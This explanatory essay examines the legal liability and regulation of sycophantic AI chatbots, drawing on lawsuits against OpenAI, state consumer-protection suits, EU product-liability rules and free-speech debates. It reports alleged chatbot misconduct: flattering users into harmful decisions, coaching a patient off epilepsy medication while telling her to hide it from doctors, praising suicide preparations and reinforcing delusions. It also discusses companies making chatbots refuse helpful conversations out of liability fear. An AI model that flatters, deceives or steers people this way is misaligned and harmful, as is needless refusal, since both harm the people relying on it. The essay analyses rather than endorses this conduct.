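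The October 2026 lawsuit over Bowen Wan's death cites OpenAI's own rules to argue that a safer design was possible. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents allege GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off her epilepsy medication in about 25 days, told her not to mention it to a doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test. According to the complaint, the medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

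Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. From this they argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". The argument is clever because its evidence of a feasible alternative comes from the company's own published priorities.

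It also has weaknesses. A program can compare an answer with a copyrighted text far more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice about medication. A total ban on medication advice would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone that a medicine is unsafe to stop suddenly. The April 2025 update showed that a rule in the Model Spec doesn't always work as a safeguard. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and noted that it has withdrawn the model Wan used. The withdrawal is relevant to whether ChatGPT endangers patients today, but not to whether OpenAI owes her parents compensation. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on it.

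### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Ayanian explains that a defendant in California is liable only if the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Experiments on sycophancy can show that flattery changes what people believe or intend on average, but a court has to decide what happened to one person.

Suppose that 4 in 10,000 distressed users of a candid chatbot come to serious harm, compared with 6 in 10,000 distressed users of a flattering one. Flattery accounts for two of those six cases, so the chance that it caused any one person's harm is only a third. Civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that causation is more likely than not. On statistics alone, a plaintiff could meet that standard only if flattery more than doubled the risk.

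Conversation records can help show whether a chatbot influenced a particular user. A court deciding whether a friend's bad advice influenced someone usually has only people's memories to rely on, but a chatbot's records can give it every message and the time the user sent it. McGuireWoods reports allegations that ChatGPT praised 23-year-old Zane Shamblin's preparations for suicide during a four-hour exchange just before his death. If the transcript supports those allegations, his parents won't need statistics to connect the conversation with his death.

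OpenAI argues that the full record in *Raine* shows that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). The company says Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors that predated his first use of it by several years. It also says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or people he trusted (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025).

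Neither argument is conclusive. A person already at serious risk can still die because of something that happened later, and the law generally holds defendants responsible for worsening an existing condition. The count of more than 100 referrals doesn't include what else ChatGPT wrote, so a reply that gave a helpline number and then agreed that life is hopeless would still count as a referral.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant caused the mental state that led to it. The alleged reinforcement of Adam's despair is therefore legally important, because it is a stronger basis for that exception than giving information to someone already determined to die.

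OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines' original complaint quoted only selected portions of the chats. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only some of them secret. A jury that reads the whole record can judge the referrals and the alleged encouragement together.

### Which losses count?

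Most of the harm researchers have linked to sycophancy would not support a product liability claim. Someone who refuses to apologise because a chatbot backed them has suffered no injury that a court will compensate. The first of the two Mondaq articles cites a December 2025 ruling in which a federal court dismissed gambling addiction claims because New York law requires physical injury for product liability.

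Dana would have a different problem, because her losses were purely financial. American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for such losses, and they limit negligence claims for them too. She would probably have a better chance arguing that the app's maker misled her by selling the chatbot as a money coach, or that it broke its contract with her employer, if that contract also protected the staff.

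Allan Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, one of the twelve, may test the law on sycophancy more directly than *Raine* does. Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a major mathematical discovery, is alive, and his main complaint is that ChatGPT agreed with him. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and that Brooks suffered a mental health crisis and serious financial and reputational harm. His case involves crisis safeguards less, so his lawyers can't easily win it without showing that the agreement itself was a defect. But OpenAI can also dispute his injuries more easily than it could dispute a death.

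### How much is the user's fault?

In its answer in *Raine*, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also said that its terms of use forbade asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. PC Gamer reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

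The terms of use are probably a weaker defence than misuse, because American courts generally don't let a company use small print to escape liability when a defective product injures someone. Misuse defeats a claim completely only if the company couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI had systems that looked for messages about self-harm, so it can hardly argue that it didn't expect such messages.

Even when a company could have foreseen the misuse, a court can reduce the compensation under comparative fault, where the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. California applies this rule to strict liability as well as negligence.

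Suppose Dana gets past the obstacle to financial claims, and a jury puts 20% of the blame on the developer, 45% on the maker of the coaching app and 35% on her for not having anyone check the accounts. The table shows who would bear her $40,000 loss. In California, any company at fault may have to pay all of a financial loss except the plaintiff's share, while in Florida each pays only its own share.

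| | Both companies can pay | App maker is bankrupt, California | App maker is bankrupt, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $8,000 | $26,000 | $8,000 |
| App maker | $18,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Dana | $14,000 | $14,000 | $32,000 |

If the jury had instead put 60% of the blame on Dana, she would recover $16,000 from solvent companies in California. In Florida she would recover nothing, because a plaintiff who is more than half to blame usually loses the whole claim. Courts judge children less strictly than adults by comparing them with a careful child of similar age and experience.

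Sycophancy makes these percentages unusually hard to set because the same event can be both the user's mistake and the product's defect. Bowen Wan was an adult, and if the allegations are right, she hid a dangerous change from her doctors. OpenAI could argue that this was her own fault, but her parents allege that ChatGPT urged her to do it. If a jury reduced their compensation because of the secrecy, it would be holding her responsible for following the advice they are suing over.

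A similar argument has been made about cars. A seat belt is supposed to protect people in crashes, including crashes they cause, so its maker arguably shouldn't pay less because the driver was careless. Florida's Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 2001, but the state's legislature reversed it ten years later. Under the same reasoning, a company selling a chatbot as a money coach couldn't blame a customer for misreading her accounts, because catching that mistake is part of the product's purpose. The company could still blame her for ignoring a clear warning.

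The user's fault matters much less when someone else is the victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both their estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's case because of the earlier state court case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, because the two deaths don't necessarily raise the same question of causation. A jury could blame Soelberg for a large part of both deaths, but it would have no such reason to blame Adams, who never took part in those conversations or accepted OpenAI's terms.

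### Lawsuits by the states

States can sue over misleading business practices without first proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes such a claim against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Under Florida's consumer protection law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The state can ask a court to stop the practice and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations where the company should have known that the practice was unfair or deceptive.

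Florida calls sycophancy a design feature and alleges that OpenAI makes money from "ChatGPT affirming whatever users tell it", because users then talk for longer, supply more training data and buy more expensive subscriptions. It also contrasts ChatGPT's reliability with OpenAI's advertising, in which Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A claim based on advertising would suit someone like Dana, because a customer who buys expertise but gets agreement instead has a straightforward complaint, even if she can't show a physical injury.

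Florida's claims are sometimes stronger than its evidence. The state cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That doesn't show sycophancy, because many of those users may have been right. The state also describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' finding of similar behaviour in 2023 models from several companies.

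The details about Brooks are more persuasive, because he was wrong about his discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one immediately. If that is true, flattery led directly to a sale, though one sale doesn't prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way.

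Florida is also suing for negligence and strict liability, so it will face some of the same arguments about products and causation as the families.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to TheWrap. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions while misleading people about its safety. They want financial penalties and changes to the company's safety practices.

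OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to the Associated Press article *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). The article notes that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Even if it is safer, that would mainly weaken their case for ordering new safeguards, because a company can still owe a penalty for conduct it has stopped.

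### New rules in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's own servers. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable alongside the company that built its model into an app, and neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

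The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link when the claimant shows it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. These rules would help a claimant who suspects that a change in the reward signal made a chatbot more agreeable but has no access to the training records.

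A company remains liable for defects it introduces through updates under its control. It can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but developers will struggle to claim this about sycophancy because researchers have described and measured it for years.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Dana couldn't use it to recover her savings. As in the United States, a court can reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

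The directive leaves unclear whether it covers a chatbot's answers. Its introductory text distinguishes software from information, which isn't a product, so a reader can't use the directive to sue over false statements in an e-book. A company could argue that a flattering answer is also just information. That argument seems less convincing when software produces the answer and adapts it to what the user appears to want, but European courts will have to decide.

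### What lawsuits can achieve, and what they can't

Unlike a regulator's warning letter, a lawsuit can win compensation for people who have suffered a loss and force a company to hand over internal documents. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs are likely to seek OpenAI's safety evaluations, product plans and records of known risks, and their emphasis on sycophantic design suggests they are confident about what those records contain. The records might also show which account of the April 2025 launch is right.

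Plaintiffs can also sue the founders and backers of the company that made the chatbot. In *Garcia*, the claims against Google and Character.AI's two founders survived an early motion to dismiss. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says the judge found she had adequately alleged that Google significantly helped the app while knowing its dangers. Investors and suppliers that might have to pay damages have a reason to ask about sycophancy before a launch.

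Companies may also change their products before any verdict because they fear having to pay. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason. Meta is a clearer example. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state.

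But litigation takes a long time. RAND's summary of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes it as "necessarily retrospective, case specific, and slow" compared with how quickly young people take up new technology. The summary cites 2025 survey data showing that 64% of American teenagers already used chatbots and 19% had used them for mental health advice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days after Judge Murphy coordinated the cases about it. Most ChatGPT users will have spent years using later models by the time a jury decides whether GPT-4o was defective.

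Settlements pay the plaintiff but leave the legal question unanswered. Garcia's case ended before anyone had to prove that the app was defective, and documents that a company hands over before a settlement may never become public. A settlement can include changes to a product, as Meta's did, but a family has much less power to demand them than 40 or more states acting together.

Liability could discourage companies from testing for sycophancy, since a test that finds it creates a record for plaintiffs to use. The National Law Review argues instead that companies with thorough, documented testing will be in a much stronger position. That is probably true of companies that act on what they find. But a company that finds sycophancy and launches anyway gives plaintiffs their best evidence, and its lawyers may advise it not to test next time.

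Courts also hear only the cases worth bringing. Dana would need experts to explain how the model worked and what a better one would have done, and their fees could easily exceed the $40,000 she lost. Her brother, whom the chatbot called jealous, has nothing to sue for.

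## Should the law decide how agreeable a chatbot may be?

A legislature could limit in advance how agreeable a chatbot may be with adults as well as children, instead of leaving the problem to lawsuits. Opponents, including technology think tanks and civil liberties groups, say that nobody can define the offence, that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's opinions and tone, that officials would end up deciding what is true, and that chatbots would get worse.

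### Can a law define sycophancy?

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from the technology think tank ITIF, calls sycophancy too broad a term to regulate. A chatbot that writes "please" and "thank you" may seem polite to one user and sycophantic to another. The digital rights group EFF has a similar worry about the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress that would ban minors from using AI companions. EFF thinks the bill's definition of a companion is so loose that it could cover a homework helper that says "good question".

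These examples are weak, because good manners don't change the content of an answer. Batzner and colleagues give critics a better argument. They reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found five main methods:

- describing the user to the model and checking whether its answers move towards that person's likely views
- asking "Are you sure?" and checking whether it drops a correct answer
- putting misleading terms in the question
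- showing it a picture with a misleading description
- having another language model judge its replies.

Testing for sycophancy by describing the user to the model may pick up ordinary personalisation, and asking "Are you sure?" can't distinguish a sycophantic model from an unreliable one. A model might do well on one test and badly on another, so a company facing a legal limit would want to choose the test.

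Batzner and colleagues' main criticism is that none of the studies measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. One used crowdworkers, but only to judge the model's overall performance. Cheng and colleagues have since filled some of this gap, and their participants often mistook flattery for objectivity. Users' perception would therefore make a poor legal standard, because it would clear the chatbots whose flattery was most convincing.

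Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his wife has died and he can't stop crying. He asks for comfort, not advice, and the chatbot says it is very sorry and that his grief makes sense after thirty years together. ELEPHANT, a test that shares several authors with the *Science* article, measures emotional validation among other behaviours, so it would probably count this reply. Li and colleagues would not, because they treat empathy as a fault only when it makes the answer less truthful or independent. Both tests are reasonable for their own purposes, but a company can't obey a legal limit on sycophancy without knowing which one applies.

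The man then adds that he should have made his wife see a doctor sooner, and the chatbot tells him it would have made no difference. Li and colleagues' test would now probably count this reply too, since the chatbot can't know that. Many decent people would say the same to a friend at a funeral, and a legislature would be rash to fine a company for it.

The law can require testing and disclosure without fixing a permitted level of agreeableness, just as it can require food labels to state sugar content without limiting it. A regulator could start with questions that have right answers and leave out conversations like the widower's. It might supply 100 sets of accounts that show a loss, and require each company to publish how often its chatbot calls the business healthy, with and without a hopeful comment from the user. If the comment raises the rate from 4% to 30%, sycophancy explains the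 extra 26 points.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a similar test for legal questions, in response to a lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life. A woman had settled a claim with Nippon, and her lawyer refused to reopen it. She asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and it said yes. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then drafted her motion to reopen the case, and that dozens of filings followed. In the proposed test, a model assesses the same letter twice, once for a user who hints that she hopes it is wrong and once for a user who gives no hint. The tester then changes a fact that matters, such as whether the woman signed a release. A good model ignores the hint but responds to the changed fact.

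Tests like these leave out a lot of social sycophancy, which is still hard to define. ITIF's own suggestion is to let parents restrict sycophantic language through their children's settings, but a company can't build that setting without defining what counts as sycophantic.

### Does the First Amendment protect flattery?

The First Amendment bars American governments from abridging freedom of speech. Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that this protection covers what chatbots write. He relies on two rights. One is the public's right to receive ideas, whatever their source. The Supreme Court upheld this right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The other is a publisher's right to editorial control. Barthold thinks a company exercises this right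 when it chooses a model's training data and guardrails, as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles.

If he is right, whether a rule holds up in court depends largely on whether it concerns the content of speech. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that single out particular messages or topics. The government must then prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible, and few rules pass that test. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers, only has to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

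A rule against agreeing too much looks like a rule about content. Barthold's example is a Michigan bill, SB 760, under which a chatbot for minors must not be foreseeably capable of various harms, including prioritising "validation of a user's beliefs". He accepts that a state might be able to justify stopping a chatbot from persuading a child to commit suicide, but doubts it could justify stopping one from agreeing too much with a child's opinions. FIRE, a free speech organisation, makes a similar objection in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026). Some bills would forbid companies from training chatbots to give "emotional support". FIRE calls this a regulation of the "tone and content" of replies.

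One reply is that a chatbot's output isn't speech because it isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing technology companies, makes this argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The judge in *Garcia* was also unwilling, at that stage, to call the output protected speech. But this reply doesn't answer the argument about the public's right to receive ideas. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the people in the postcard case relied on their own rights, not those of the foreign governments that sent the propaganda.

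In a more moderate reply, *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, Thayer (2026) argues that chatbots are interactive services rather than public squares, so the First Amendment protects them much less. He uses this argument to defend age checks, parental oversight and transparency, none of which dictates a chatbot's opinions.

Others reply that the law can regulate a product's design. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) reports that some product liability scholars argue companies may be liable for companions that foster dependence. It also notes that family law already intervenes in intimate relationships to deal with abuse and neglect. Opponents respond that calling something a design doesn't change what the rule restricts. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* argues that the harm alleged in *Garcia* came entirely from the chatbot's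 words, so liability for it would restrict content.

AEI's argument is convincing against a limit on "excessive praise", because a court would have to judge the praise itself. It is less convincing against a rule that a chatbot's reading of a document must not depend on what the user hopes to hear. Such a rule doesn't favour any message, because the chatbot may call a set of accounts strong or weak as long as it tells every user the same thing. A company could still claim that adapting its opinions to the reader is an editorial choice, and it is hard to predict what a court would decide.

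Even the opponents accept that the state may punish deception, which makes this the best reply to them. FIRE says that existing law covers fraud, whether or not someone uses AI to commit it. Barthold would allow a state to ban chatbots from falsely claiming a professional licence or from deceiving people into relying on them instead of a doctor. If a state punished the maker of Dana's app for hiding its instruction to keep customers motivated, it would be regulating the company's claims about its product, not the chatbot's opinion of a café. But the company could then comply by disclosing the instruction, without removing it.

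### Who would decide what is true?

A duty to correct users who are wrong requires someone to decide who is wrong. This is harmless when the subject is a café's accounts, but much more dangerous when a user says that a tax cut paid for itself or that immigration raises crime. Barthold asks both conservatives and liberals to imagine their political enemies controlling what chatbots say.

A recent federal proposal shows that this concern is realistic. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that steering a model's output against consumers' reasonable expectations may deceive them, even if a company does so to comply with state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would act against companies that allegedly distort outputs to serve undisclosed objectives,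 including ideological ones.

EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would make the agency "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", a judgement that depends on viewpoint. It also warned of jawboning, in which officials informally pressure companies to change lawful speech. FIRE makes much the same objection to S 5668, a New York chatbot liability bill. It says the bill would let the government punish speech it considers false whenever it could point to a supposed injury.

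A law against chatbot flattery could require only that the substance of an answer stay the same whatever the user's politics, not that the answer be true. A tester might ask 200 questions about policy twice, once as a supporter of the policy and once as an opponent. If the substance changes in 30 of the 200 pairs, the failure rate is 15%, and the tester can calculate it without knowing the right answers. Officials also couldn't use the rule to punish a consistent model for opinions they disliked.

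Such a rule would miss a model that gives everyone the same wrong answer. Someone would also have to choose the questions and decide which differences between answers are acceptable, since a chatbot may reasonably discuss farm subsidies differently with a farmer and a student. Publishing the questions would let critics check them for bias, but companies could then train their models to pass, so a regulator might have to publish old questions and keep the current ones secret. The second part of the Stanford test, which changes a fact that should matter, would be risky for political questions because people disagree about which facts matter.

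The FTC's theory could even be used against sycophancy. The Stanford article suggests that a company may deceive people if it secretly steers its chatbot towards keeping them engaged, because they didn't ask for that either. This is the article's inference, as the FTC's proposal mentions neither sycophancy nor engagement. The FTC also says truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent the deception, so this approach too might lead only to better disclosure.

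### Would regulation make chatbots worse?

Complying costs small companies more per customer. If an independent test costs $50,000, a company with ten million users pays half a cent for each, while one with 2,000 users pays $25. ITIF also warns that vague duties to prevent harm lead to expensive, frivolous lawsuits, which small companies can least afford. A legislature could exempt small companies, but their customers would lose the protection, and a flattering money-coaching chatbot does as much harm to each customer whether its company is large or small. A cheap standard test supplied by the regulator would probably be better.

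Companies may also respond by making their chatbots refuse to discuss difficult subjects. Barthold expects laws like Utah's HB 452, which regulates mental health chatbots, to have this effect because nobody can say exactly where life advice ends and therapy begins. Suppose a conversation about grief earns a company one cent and has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1,000 claim. The expected cost is ten cents, so the company is better off refusing, even if nearly all of these conversations would have helped someone, because it pays nothing for withholding help.

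A test can address this problem by counting refusals as failures too. The Stanford test does so and also penalises disagreement by default, so a company couldn't improve its score by making its chatbot silent or contrary. For users in crisis, Barthold suggests requiring a referral to a helpline without requiring the chatbot to end the conversation.

The objection about warmth is harder to answer. ITIF points out that chatbots are available at any hour to lonely young people who may have no one else to talk to. It argues that removing sycophancy would remove much of what people come for, and cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that users prefer sycophantic models. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, but the *Nature* study showed that training for warmth can also increase sycophancy. A company worried about penalties might therefore make its chatbot colder. Lawmakers could discourage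 this by having companies test whether people in distress still find the chatbot supportive.

The burdens of regulation are easier to justify if the benefits are clear. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) lists sycophancy among the designs associated with emotional and relational harm, but finds little evidence so far that such designs cause harm across the population. The limited evidence is a good reason not to start with the most restrictive rules, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because companies hold much of the missing evidence and a testing duty would make them produce more.

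### Which kinds of rule are most open to these objections?

Washington's and California's limits on praise aren't in force yet, so courts have had little chance to consider them. Past rulings on other technologies still suggest a rough ranking of the kinds of rule, from least to most vulnerable to legal challenge.

| Kind of rule | Definition | Free speech | Official truth | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
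| Duty to test before launch | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Duty to disclose results or aims | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Ban on a design aim, such as making users dependent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Limits on what a chatbot says to minors | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Prescribed replies | High | High | High | High |

A duty to test chatbots is the least vulnerable to legal challenge because it doesn't require the company to tell the public anything or make its chatbot give any particular reply. The privacy organisation EPIC, which supports regulation, asked Maryland's legislators to add testing requirements to a chatbot bill and change other parts that a court might strike down. A duty to report to the state is more vulnerable. Barthold cites *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court blocked a requirement that websites report how they believed their content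 might harm minors. California's new risk assessments for companion chatbots could face a similar challenge.

Courts more readily uphold mandatory disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and that prevent deception in a commercial transaction. Coleman (2026) told Kentucky legislators that courts often strike down disclosures that are subjective or editorial. So a law could more safely require a disclosure such as "this chatbot agreed with 30% of users who misread their accounts" than one such as "this chatbot may flatter you too much".

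Even laws that require only factual disclosures may be vulnerable to free speech challenges. LawAI reports on xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. The judge let the law stay in effect, but said that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" on free speech grounds.

A ban on designing chatbots to make users dependent would target a company's internal decisions and wouldn't require it to check anyone's age. Barthold would answer that films and newspapers also try to hold people's attention. The state would need internal documents to prove that a company intended to make users dependent, and the company might avoid putting that intent in writing.

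Limits for minors are more popular, but they aren't necessarily easier to defend in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, it upheld age checks for online pornography. Thayer thinks recent rulings such as *Paxton* strengthen the case for child safety rules on chatbots, while Barthold argues that *Paxton* covers only material obscene for minors. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* argues that a ban on companion chatbots for minors is unconstitutional. Age checks also affect adults, who may have to identify themselves to use a chatbot. Restrictions on stored memory seem easier to defend than limits on praise, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

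Legal requirements that prescribe a chatbot's replies are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Nippon wants a court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. According to the Stanford article, such an order would be hard to write because the court would have to specify which answers ChatGPT must refuse, in which contexts, and how to measure compliance. Barthold thinks a narrow duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line might still survive strict scrutiny, but he worries that letting people sue over every violation would produce referrals at "odd and annoying moments".

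Companies can satisfy the most defensible rules without changing their products. A company could run the required test, publish a poor result and launch anyway. The result would have helped Dana only if she or her employer had read it, or if having to publish it had led the company to fix the app first. Still, the objections are strong enough that a legal limit on agreeableness for all adults would be a mistake. Legislators who want more than disclosure would do better to ban specific deceptions, such as selling a chatbot as a financial adviser while secretly instructing it to encourage every plan.

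## How should the burden be divided?

A ban on specific deceptions would not stop most sycophancy, because a chatbot can flatter people even when nobody has lied about the product. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have proposed several principles for deciding who should prevent this kind of harm or bear its consequences. These principles lead to much the same conclusion about developers' responsibility but different conclusions about users' responsibility.

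### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest total cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) turned this idea into a test for courts in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of an article in the *Yale Law Journal*. The court would ask only which party was better placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and to act on that comparison. In a negligence case, the court makes the comparison itself.

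A victim's carelessness shouldn't cancel a company's liability completely. Suppose a company could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the company pays nothing whenever the victim was careless, it may skip the $5 precaution and expect the victim to spend $50. The accident doesn't happen, but preventing it costs $45 more than necessary. A developer that could escape liability whenever a user failed to check an answer would have the same incentive to leave precautions to users.

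Warnings don't necessarily shift the burden to users either. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Knowing the figure helps users little unless they can find out whether they are at special risk and can buy something else instead. The manufacturer can do more, such as look for a safer design or develop a test that identifies the people at risk. A warning that chatbots flatter people has the same weakness, because Dana would have learned from it that some answers are flattering, but not whether hers was.

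### What the cheapest solution might be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sycophancy costs 100 million users $5 billion a year. The developer can remove 60% of this harm for $100 million. Alternatively, every user can spend two hours a year checking answers, which removes 30% of the harm and costs $3 billion if their time is worth $15 an hour. Separately, a firm with 200 analysts loses $1 million a year because its chatbot agrees with their mistakes, and it can halve that loss by spending $100,000 on review.

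| | Developer's fix | Checking by all users | Review by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 million | $3 billion | $100,000 |
| Loss prevented | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $500,000 |
| Net benefit | $2.9 billion | −$1.5 billion | $400,000 |
| Loss prevented per dollar spent | $30 | $0.50 | $5 |

Checking makes sense for the firm but not for the average user, mainly because the firm has more to lose. An average user loses $50 a year and would spend $30 worth of time to save $15. For each analyst, the firm loses $5,000 and spends $500 to save $2,500.

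The firm's review would still be worth paying for after the developer's fix. If the fix also removed 60% of the firm's loss, $400,000 would remain, and the review would halve that, saving twice what it costs. For the average user, checking would become even worse value, costing $30 to save $6. So in this example the developer should fix the model for everyone, and people with a lot at stake should also check.

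Dana is one of those people. If there was even a one in 100 chance that the chatbot would mislead her into losing her $40,000, her expected loss was $400. The fix would reduce that to $160. Two hours of checking would then take $30 worth of her time and reduce her expected loss by another $48.

Some of these conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Checking would be worthwhile for the average user if it took less than an hour a year without the fix, or less than 24 minutes a year with it. A standing instruction takes a few minutes to write, so it might be worthwhile even though checking every answer isn't. The firm's review would stop paying for itself if it prevented less than a tenth of the loss, which could happen if reviewers read the chatbot's answer first and simply agreed with it.

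The case for the developer's fix is harder to overturn, since it would be worth $100 million even if it removed only 3% of the harm. But the fix would do more harm than good if it made the chatbot so cold or argumentative that the average user lost more than $29 a year in usefulness.

Nobody knows these figures, and it's hard to put a price on a missing apology. Calabresi and Hirschoff's version of the test is useful here because a court doesn't need to know the total harm to see that a developer with millions of conversations can estimate it better than any user can. The firm, unlike the developer, knows what a mistake costs its clients.

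### Control, knowledge and profit

The cheapest solution may be unfair. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* discusses a household living next to a polluting factory. If society wants the factory's products and moving the household costs less than stopping the pollution, the household might have to move, although it did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, if retraining a model cost billions and checking its answers took users five minutes, users should do the checking even though the developer caused the problem.

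Many people think responsibility, like blame, should depend on control and knowledge. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young calls this view the liability model in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). On this view, the developer is responsible for the reward signals it chose and the deployer for its system prompt. Users control their wording, but few know how much it affects the answer.

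Assigning responsibility by control usually picks out the same party as assigning it by the cost of avoiding harm. The Federalist Society points out that a factory is often the cheapest cost avoider because it knows most about its own operations and has most control over them. The two principles give different answers when a person who did nothing wrong could cheaply avoid the harm.

Another common principle is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs. It would stop a company from keeping the revenue from a flattering chatbot while its customers absorb the losses. But profit is a poor guide to who should reduce the flattery, because an investor may gain from it without knowing how to reduce it, and users who enjoy it benefit too. The principle is more useful for deciding who should pay for measures such as independent tests.

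### Young's shared responsibility

Young thought the liability model was necessary but incomplete, because some harms arise when many people follow ordinary rules. Her main example was sweatshops. A retailer orders clothes from an importer, which buys from an exporter, which hires contractors, who use many small factories. One American retailer, J.C. Penney, had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners say competition forces them to keep wages low, governments say they need the investment, and retailers don't own the factories. Young still wanted to punish owners who broke the law, but she thought two more factories would probably open for every one that closed.

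Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to such a process shares a responsibility to change it, even if they aren't to blame for it. They can meet this responsibility only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't improve a factory. Even the workers share it, because they know the conditions best and have the strongest interest in changing them. But they often need support from more powerful people.

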